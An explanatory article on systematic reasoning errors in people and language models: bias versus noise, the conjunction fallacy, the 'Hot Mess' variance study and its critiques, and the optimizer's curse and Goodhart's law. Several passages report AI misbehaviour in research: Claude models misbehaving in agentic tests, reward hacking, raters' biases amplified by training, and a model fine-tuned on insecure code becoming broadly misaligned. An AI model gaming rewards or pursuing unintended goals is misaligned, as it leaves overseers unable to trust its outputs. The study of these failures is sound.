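# Systematic Reasoning Errors That Arise Without an Adversary

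## What makes a reasoning error systematic, and what "no adversary" means

A systematic reasoning error is a mistake that a reasoner makes in the same direction each time it does the same task. The reasoner can be a person, a committee or a computer program. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since the 1970s, mostly under the name "cognitive biases". Researchers now run many of the same experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. Such an error can arise even when nobody is trying to mislead the reasoner. It may come from a mental shortcut that usually works, or from the examples and rewards that shaped the reasoner.

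### Systematic error and noise

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement, and the rest is random error. Anyone who knows the size of a systematic error can correct for it, even without knowing its cause.

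Judgments contain both systematic error, or bias, and noise, which is the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a judge scores the same essay many times on a scale from 0 to 1, each time afresh, and the right score is 0.6. If the scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their own average) of 0.2, then the bias is 0.1 and the noise, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.2.

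To see how the two combine, write the error on one attempt as b + e, where b is the fixed 0.1 and e is the changing part, which averages zero. Squaring gives b² + 2be + e². Over many attempts the middle term averages out to nothing, which leaves:

mean squared error = b² + average of e² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

Noise makes up four fifths of the error here. But if the judge averages 100 independent attempts, the noise term falls to 0.04/100 = 0.0004 while the bias term stays at 0.01, so nearly all of the remaining 0.0104 is bias.

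In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls this equation trivial but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He adds that noise is easier to measure, because measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. To measure noise, an organisation can give the same case to several employees and see how much their judgments differ. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was about 55 percent.

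Kahneman is mainly interested in noise between people. For an AI system, the natural comparison is between runs of the same system. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) define bias and variance (the squared size of the noise) by running one trained model, unchanged, many times on the same task and separating the part of its error that stays constant across runs from the part that varies.

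### Coherence and accuracy

A judgment can fail on accuracy, which is agreement with the facts, or on coherence, which is agreement with the reasoner's other judgments under the laws of logic and probability. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain tomorrow a credence (a subjective probability) of 0.9, and no rain 0.1, is coherent but very inaccurate. Someone who gives a fair coin a 0.52 chance of heads and a 0.52 chance of tails is close to the facts in both cases but incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

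Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, use both standards, counting logically incoherent answers as well as factually wrong ones as failures. Researchers can test coherence without an answer key. This matters for probabilities because, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, events outside games of chance often have no single correct probability, and people with different knowledge may reasonably disagree. Probability theory only constrains how one person's probabilities fit together. If two of that person's probabilities conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which.

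Their best-known example involves the simplest of these constraints, the conjunction rule. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because A is true in every case where A and B are both true. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, 31, single, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, and swapping the order of the options made no difference.

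People who make this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, seem to judge how well each statement resembles Linda instead of how probable it is. The feminist detail improves the resemblance but lowers the probability. When Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to rank eight statements about Linda by resemblance and others to rank them by probability, the average rankings correlated at 0.98.

The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried several rewordings to address this possibility.

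| Form of the question | Respondents | Share who put "feminist bank teller" higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
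| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

Wording and education affect how often people commit the fallacy, so it has no single rate. The direction of the error was more consistent. In the "whether or not" version, 57% rated the conjunction higher and only 16% rated it lower, whereas careless answers would have split about equally. Misreading explains doctors' answers even less well. When internists ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had interpreted the symptoms, 60 had understood each as one among several that the patient might have.

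Each student answered only once, so the 85% describes an error that many people share, but nobody showed that any one of them would repeat it. An AI system can be tested for this by giving it the same problem many times. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities to other software instead of writing text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 runs. It then answered an edited version, again with one occupation and one activist group, incorrectly in all 500 runs, with an average confidence of about 95%. Because its choices did not vary, asking again or taking a majority vote over all 500 runs would not have corrected the error.

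In the same study, whether an error looked systematic also depended on what counted as "the same task". Over 30 further conjunction problems, with 500 runs each, Jev was wrong in 54% of responses. That is close to the rate of a coin toss, but Jev was wrong every time on nine of the problems and right every time on eleven. On two others, accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the researchers reversed the answer order. Someone who always listed the options in the same order would see either a systematic error or no error on those two problems, while someone who shuffled them would see noise. Anyone who claims that an error is systematic therefore needs to say what stayed fixed between attempts.

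### Where a fault comes from and who uses it

An adversary is someone or something that chooses inputs to make the reasoner fail. The conjunction results don't require one, and neither does the result of another experiment by Imperatrice and colleagues, in which Jev had to set a sentence of 3 to 9 months for shoplifting. Before the facts of the case, Jev was given the sum of two dice, which had no bearing on the case. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the sum was 2 and 6.81 months when it was 12.

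A prosecutor, or anyone else who knew about this weakness, might exploit it by mentioning a large, irrelevant number somewhere in the file. The effect is small, about half a month, but it is reliable, and an error is exploitable when another party or a search process can reliably turn it to the reasoner's loss. Answer order could give such a party more influence. When Jev chose between two safety programmes in one task, it picked the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs under one order and 65.6% under the other, so a party with a stake in the decision could benefit from choosing the order.

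How an error arises and whether someone can exploit it are separate questions. An error can be harmless for years because nobody has noticed it or because no decision depends on it. It becomes harmful when somebody finds it. If a reasoner's credences are incoherent, for example, a bettor can sometimes arrange bets on which the reasoner will lose money whatever happens. Random errors are harder to exploit because they may not recur, but someone who can ask as often as they like can wait for a bad answer.

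Researchers also pick questions on which they expect failure, which complicates the idea of "no adversary." Tversky and Kahneman wrote Linda's description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, and they say they constructed their problems to elicit conjunction errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version of the puzzle. The edited text states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The question now contains the answer, but a model that repeats the solution to the famous version gets it wrong.

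These tests are still measurements. The question contains no false statement, the reasoner can reach the correct answer, and the researcher learns something from whichever answer comes back. Any fault it reveals was already there. An adversary wants the reasoner to fail and will keep changing the input until that happens. Tversky and Kahneman instead spent much of their effort trying to get people to obey the rule, through what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations." Such tests don't measure how often the error occurs in ordinary life, and Tversky and Kahneman warn against reading their percentages that way.

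The line between errors that need an adversary and errors that don't is not always clear. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight language models a set of standard probability exercises and a set of counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the first set and 0.59 on the second, an ordinary measurement with no adversary involved. They also put misleading suggestions into the prompt, the text that a model receives, which lowered performance by up to 34% and affected every model. Planting a suggestion to mislead a model is an adversary's method, but a student who mentions her own wrong answer when she asks for help puts much the same words into the prompt in good faith. The models' readiness to give way to such suggestions is therefore a fault that can appear without an adversary. Someone who searches for the most damaging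 suggestion is still an adversary, even if they end up with the same words as the student.

### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The result, called a base model, can only continue text. An explainer from the University of New Mexico gives the example of a person who writes that they feel overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model treats this message as text to continue, because nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation.

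Further training turns the base model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers. People then rate or compare answers it produces, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were at first the only source of feedback good enough to train reward models, and that cheaper machine-generated data became an option as the models improved.

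Bias can enter at every stage without an attacker. Song and colleagues trace cognitive biases in language models to human errors in the text, the design of the network, and the raters. Even the developer can find it hard to tell which of these caused a given bias. When Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in tests as agents, the company considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or had failed to remove behaviour that came from the base model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* settles mostly on the second explanation.

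Noise comes from random sampling. A model writes its answer one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

Each piece the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can work through a problem in steps. Given 17 × 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408, instead of producing 408 in one go. Written reasoning like this before the final answer is called a chain of thought. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits techniques of this kind with significant recent gains in capability. But a wrong step also stays in the input, and later steps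 can build on it.

### Why an error that repeats matters for alignment

Hägele and colleagues connect noise and bias to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A system whose failures are mostly noise will cause something like industrial accidents, and running it again often fixes the problem. A system whose failures are mostly bias fails the same way each time, and in the worst case it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. However, bias doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal, since Jev's 500 wrong answers would count as pure bias but serve no goal that anyone can name. Still, a system with a wrong goal would probably make biased errors, which is reason enough to study them.

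Bias in human raters is a more immediate concern. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, explains that human judgments serve as training signals and that raters have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Suppose raters score an answer 0.1 too high whenever it sounds confident, and their scores also vary randomly by 0.2. Over thousands of ratings, the random variation cancels out but the 0.1 bias remains.

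Reinforcement learning then searches by trying many answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can find and strengthen a confident tone because it adds 0.1 to the score every time, whereas a lucky score from a distracted rater raises one answer once and gives the model no pattern to learn. This can happen even though no one set out to deceive anybody, and the raters may be unable to notice it. AISI describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

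## How much of a language model's error is systematic

How much repeated runs can help a model depends on how much of its error is noise. The "Hot Mess" study by Hägele and colleagues tries to measure that proportion. Its name comes from a 2023 conjecture by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent systems are less single-minded and more of a "hot mess". His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, machines, organisations and well-known humans by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue a goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. The new study runs AI models repeatedly instead of relying on people's impressions.

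### Splitting a model's error

The researchers put the same question to one trained model at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele and colleagues report variance divided by total error. This fraction is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no systematic part. They first called it "incoherence", then renamed it "error-incoherence" after readers took it to mean something broader. It is unrelated to coherence between credences, so "variance share" is a safer name.

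A question with two options shows how the share behaves. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and suppose that the model must commit fully to one of them. The Brier score, a common squared measure of error, adds up the squared differences between the entries, so a wrong answer costs 2 and a right answer costs 0. If the model is right in a fraction p of its runs, its average answer is (p, 1 − p). Bias² is the squared distance from there to (1, 0), and variance is the rest of the error:

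Bias² = 2(1 − p)²

Variance = 2p(1 − p)

Error = 2(1 − p)

| Right answers in 10 runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

Variance divided by error is p, so in this case variance's share of the error equals accuracy. From the first row to the last, bias and variance both shrink, but variance's share triples because bias shrinks faster.

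The variance share is more informative when two models are equally accurate over several questions, because it can show that they fail differently. Suppose one model is always right on one question and always wrong on another, while a second model is right half the time on both. Both models are 50% accurate. If we add up the errors over both questions, the variance share is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second.

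### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested leading reasoning models of summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) and added the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families for some comparisons of model size. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 subjects), and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs graded by automatic tests. The models also answered questions about their own attitudes, such as how they felt about being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs combined ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt with three samples for each set, so a model that changed its answer because the examples changed counted as noisy.

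For a more controlled test, the team trained small models from scratch, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models then took 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. The distance between the lowest point and the average end point measures the bias, and the scatter of the end points measures the variance.

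The most consistent result was that the share of error due to variance rose on every task with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions or steps. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected.

Model size had no such consistent effect. MMLU questions were grouped by how long a reference model, Qwen3 32B, reasoned about them. As Qwen3 models grew larger, the variance share fell on the easier questions and rose on the hardest ones. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. The variance share also rose on the hardest group for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. In the controlled test, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

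Raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much it reasons, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. To test averaging, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change, as theory predicts. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging ten independent answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.018 and the variance share from 90% to 47%. But averaging can't undo an action, such as deleting a file, that an agent has already taken.

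### What a rising share leaves out

Variance share is a poor guide to danger, as critics noted soon after the study appeared. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a Bias² of 0.000001 has a variance share of 99.9%, but it makes very little error of either kind. A program that always prints the same wrong answer has a variance share of 0.

In the revised account of their work, Hägele and colleagues answer that they want to know what errors look like, not how often they occur. They have also argued that a powerful system would be less threatening if it pursued wrong goals only erratically, because separate runs would not push in the same direction. That is a fair point about the type of failure, but a forecast of harm also needs the size of both bias and variance and the harm done by each failure, and one erratic action can do great damage. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who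 finds a high variance share reassuring.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem, which affects the result on model size. For multiple-choice questions, the main results of the Hot Mess study use a logarithmic error score instead of the Brier score. When each run gives a single letter, the "average" answer under this score lands almost entirely on the most common letter. If m is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer and g the fraction that give the right answer, the variance share on one question is approximately:

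(1 − m) / (1 − g)

Whenever the most common answer is right, m equals g and the share is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes mistakes. Graham and colleagues used the study's own code to score two made-up models. The one that was right in 8 of 9 runs scored 1.000, and the one that gave the same wrong answer in 8 runs and the right answer in the other scored 0.125.

The problem also affects whole tests, because the study adds up variance and error over all questions before dividing. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on five of them and is right in 8 of 10 runs on each of the others. Of its 60 misses, 10 differ from its usual answer to the question, a share of 17%. A larger model is always right on the first five questions and right in 9 of 10 runs on each of the others. It has only 5 misses, but all of them differ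 from its usual answer, so its share is about 100%. The larger model therefore scores as more of a hot mess, even though it is more accurate and more consistent.

Graham and colleagues then went back to the data with four other measures:

- how widely the answers spread;
- how often two runs disagree;
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right.

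On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. This is strong evidence against the idea that larger models become more erratic in the ordinary sense. The variance share need not rise with accuracy, since it fell on the easier MMLU questions as accuracy improved. A rise in that share on the hardest questions means only that bias shrank faster than variance.

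### Long reasoning and hard questions

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, and they get more of those wrong. The link between length and variance share might therefore reflect difficulty alone. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. On GPQA, the longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had a much higher variance share. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

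This comparison answers the simplest version of the objection. It also avoids the problem with accuracy, because accuracy barely differs between the two halves. Across questions, models are less accurate where they reason longer. In the two-option example, lower accuracy would reduce the variance share, but the share rose with longer reasoning.

The study does not establish that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because the models, not the researchers, determined how long each run lasted. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can do so for several. A model may also write more when its early reasoning has left several answers open. The budget experiment gives some support to explanations of this kind, because deliberately allowing more reasoning slightly lowered the variance share in most models. That test is also imperfect,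 since the companies do not publish how their budget settings work. Unusually long reasoning still looks like a useful warning of erratic error, but Hägele and colleagues did not test the suggestion that small deviations build up from step to step.

Another critique, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, accepts the trend but argues that the variance term combines three faults. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up information it needed, or weigh its values badly. The post proposes repeating a failed task with the forgotten information placed just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, the lost information caused the failure. The post reports no results, so its prediction that lost information explains most of the variance is still a guess. But the post is right that a high variance share does not identify a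 cause.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what they can say about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. For open-ended questions about safety, they turned each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. This measures variance but not bias, so they could not calculate what share of the error was systematic.

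Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, bases a policy objection on this limit. She worries that organisations told to expect erratic failures would not look for what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent and keeps passing its checks while its answers gradually move away from the facts. Kinne founded a company that is developing a method for detecting such drift, but she offers no measurements of it in language models. Her main example is a study of AI medical devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation.

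The objection is partly right. Steady drift away from the truth is bias, and the decomposition would count it as such given up-to-date correct answers. Without them, nobody can calculate how much of the error is bias, and a consistent model may look reliable. The advice to concentrate on accidents therefore does not follow for work in which nobody checks the answers.

### How often the same wrong answer returns

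Several other studies test directly whether wrong answers repeat. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that accept images could follow a path and list eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong list in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model, and in more than half of cases for most models. So many lists are possible that unrelated errors would rarely match this often.

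Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, drew 20 answers per question and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option more than random choice among the options would predict, and on many questions they were all identical. Clustering was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. Some of it comes from how the questions were selected, because a wrong answer can be the most common one only if the model gives it often. The selection also leaves out questions that a model usually gets right, where much of the variance in the Hot Mess study arises. The two results are compatible because a larger model can have fewer questions where its most common answer is wrong and still repeat the same wrong answer more consistently on those questions.

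An audit of repeated sampling, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), had several people run the same GPQA questions. With gpt-4.1, 28% of distinct cases were confidently wrong for every person who ran them, and 50% for at least one. But shuffling the options showed that answers depended partly on the order of the options, and a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as right. A model that consistently answers a mislabelled question correctly will appear to have a systematic error.

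*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, concludes that false beliefs, not chance, cause the overwhelming majority of errors. This is the boldest conclusion of the studies covered here, but it rests on less direct evidence. The test asked each question twice, with a different set of documents each time. One Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to err with the second set if it had erred with the first, and for the other models the figure ranged from 3.0 to 6.8.

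These ratios don't support that conclusion, because questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model guesses at random between two options on one question in ten and has a 1% chance of error on the rest, with every attempt independent. An error with the second set of documents is then about 12 times as likely after an error with the first set than after a correct answer, even though the model doesn't favor the wrong answer on any question. Under the two-option formula, 57% of its error would be variance. Comparing the wrong answers themselves, as *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* does, is a better test.

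These studies don't give a general figure for the share of error that is systematic. That share depends on the task, the model's accuracy, and what stays fixed between runs. In the Hot Mess study, systematic error on ordinary test questions, including hard ones, shrank as models got larger. The other studies still found a good deal of persistent error.

### Rewards and goals in the bias term

An unintended goal shows up as bias only if the model pursues it consistently and its behaviour reveals the goal during measurement. A model deliberately trained to misbehave may not be that consistent. Graham and colleagues asked ordinary chat models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and the models rarely contradicted themselves. Earlier researchers had found that training models to write code with hidden security flaws makes them misbehave more widely. A version of GPT-4.1 given this further training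 was much less consistent. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. This model had also lost some general ability (its score on school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%), so its contradictions may partly reflect that damage.

Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of bias. One is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded. The other is the gap between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. The second includes badly specified goals in general and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this second kind, because an answer key or an automatic test determined what counted as success. Their prediction of erratic failures therefore applies to goals that nobody trained for, and they conclude that research on reward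 hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

More capable models may not narrow this second gap. As models get better at doing what training rewards, variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink towards zero, but any flaw in the reward, such as the raters' preference for confident answers, would remain.

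## Overestimates produced by choosing the best-looking option

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even when no single estimate is biased. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error happened to favour it, and picking the highest selects for both, whereas averaging the estimates would cancel their noise. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, with analysts in mind who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the top one. The same thing happens when software writes many answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score.

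### Why the winning estimate is too high

Call the true value of an option μ and its estimate V. The estimates are unbiased, so over many repetitions each V averages out to its μ. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the effect by comparing the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

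The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, and that error averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise ever gives another option the highest estimate.

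In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options each have a true value of zero. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed (bell-curve) errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that amount on average. If the standard deviation were $10 million, the average shortfall would be $8.5 million.

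The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Differences in true value reduce the effect, because luck then changes the choice less often. Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published disappointments too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them:

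| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Shared errors also reduce the overestimate that comes from choosing the best-looking option. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together without changing which plan looks best. The estimates may all be badly wrong, but choosing the highest adds no further bias.

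### Unequal noise

Some options are harder to estimate than others. Suppose two options are both truly worth zero, but one is estimated with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. Each has the higher estimate half the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 1.26 on average. Most of this comes from the noisier option, whose estimate is too high by 2.27 on average when it is chosen, compared with 0.25 when the other is chosen.

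The option with the highest estimate is often still the best choice. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the optimistic forecast, not the decision. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the decision can be wrong too. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a nearly exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels is 60, so choosing the box with the highest estimate yields 45 coins instead of about 50.

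### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how the true values of such options are distributed before anyone estimates them. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

m + w(V − m), where w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Here m is the average true value. Suppose m is 0 and both variances are 1. Then w is 1/2, and an estimate of 2 should be read as 1.

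An estimate of 2 could come from an option worth 2 with no error, or from one worth 0 with an error of 2. Under a normal distribution, a true value of v combined with an error of 2 − v becomes less likely as v² + (2 − v)² grows. This sum is 4 in both of those cases but only 2 when the true value and the error are both 1, which is the most likely combination and also the average one.

The correction, halving the estimate, still works after someone has picked the option that looks best, because options with an estimate of 2 are worth 1 on average whether or not that estimate was the highest. With ten such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.18 and the option behind it is worth about 1.09 on average, so halving the estimate removes the average disappointment.

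### When the assumed spread is wrong

Ben-Haim's objection to this remedy is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. If the assumed variance of true values is 1 and the actual variance is different, halving is the wrong correction:

| Actual variance of true values | Correct reading of an estimate of 2 | Error from reading it as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 too high |
| 1 | 1.0 | none |
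| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 too low |

Assuming too wide a spread leaves part of the overestimate in place, while assuming too narrow a spread undervalues good options. A normal prior also gives little probability to rare, outstanding options, so it can lower the estimate for a real discovery too far.

If all options have the same prior and the same noise, assuming the wrong spread of true values changes the forecast but not the ranking. If the noise is unequal, it can also change the ranking. Suppose option A has an estimate of 2 and a noise variance of 1, while option B has an estimate of 4 and a noise variance of 4. If the assumed variance of true values is 1, the corrected estimates are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. If the assumed variance is 4, they are 1.6 and 2.0, so B ranks higher.

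The variance of the estimates across options is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, so anyone who knows the noise variance can subtract it to estimate how much the true values vary. This works well with hundreds of comparable options and poorly with five.

### A test in self-improving systems

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much selection inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four new versions of its instruction. The software scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above this held-out accuracy. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

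After the first round, most proposed rewrites made the model worse, so the curse could occur even with a single proposal. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. The loop accepts it only if noise raises its measured accuracy by more than that, and when this happens, the noise adds 1.53 standard deviations on average. The accepted rewrite therefore appears to raise accuracy by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, though it lowers it by 1.

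GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, gave similarly inflated results when it selected prompts by their scores on 16 questions. Its apparent gain was 38.8 points on a question-classification task, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on a task of sorting bank customers' queries, where the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so their published results don't have this problem.

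The Bayesian correction worked for forecasting. Hu and Tang estimated w from the loop's own data and used it to shrink each winner's lead over the average of its round. With 16 questions, this reduced the average overestimate of that lead from 5.0 points to within 0.6.

Using a Bayesian rule to accept rewrites, with a prior taken from pilot runs, did not lead to better decisions over a whole run. Loops that used the rule finished 2.1 points below loops that kept the top scorer, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule was clearly worse on one task, by 5.7 points, where the prior came from a single pilot run. The theory also assumes fresh test questions in every round, but these loops reused the same ones.

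### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure, or proxy, can fail to achieve the goal behind it.

The regressional variant is selection on a noisy proxy. In Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a very high proxy value usually includes some luck. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to correct, because Bayesian correction handles it. Stronger selection still helps when the noise is normally distributed. In the example with variances of 1, the chosen option is worth 1.09 on average with ten options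 and about 1.4 with thirty.

In the extremal variant, optimization reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases. The causal variant arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but searching for long answers produces length without quality. The adversarial variant requires a person or an AI system to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

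Correcting for noise doesn't solve the extremal and causal variants, because the correction relies on the relationship between proxy and goal among ordinary options. That relationship no longer holds when selection reaches extreme cases or changes what produces a high score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors that have nothing to do with quality can make a high score worthless if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0, and the scorer adds a random error. The chance that an answer with a given score is right depends on the distribution of the error:

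| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 (exponential tails) | Heavy-tailed error (density falls as 1/size³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | virtually 100% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong answer needs an error of 5 to score 5, while a right answer needs an error of only 4. Under the normal distribution, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so a score of 5 is strong evidence that the answer is right. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right or wrong.

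Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N selection, in which software generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume that true quality has an upper limit and that scoring errors are independent of true quality. As N grows, the average quality of the chosen answer approaches the maximum if the errors are normally distributed and levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the average quality of a randomly chosen answer.

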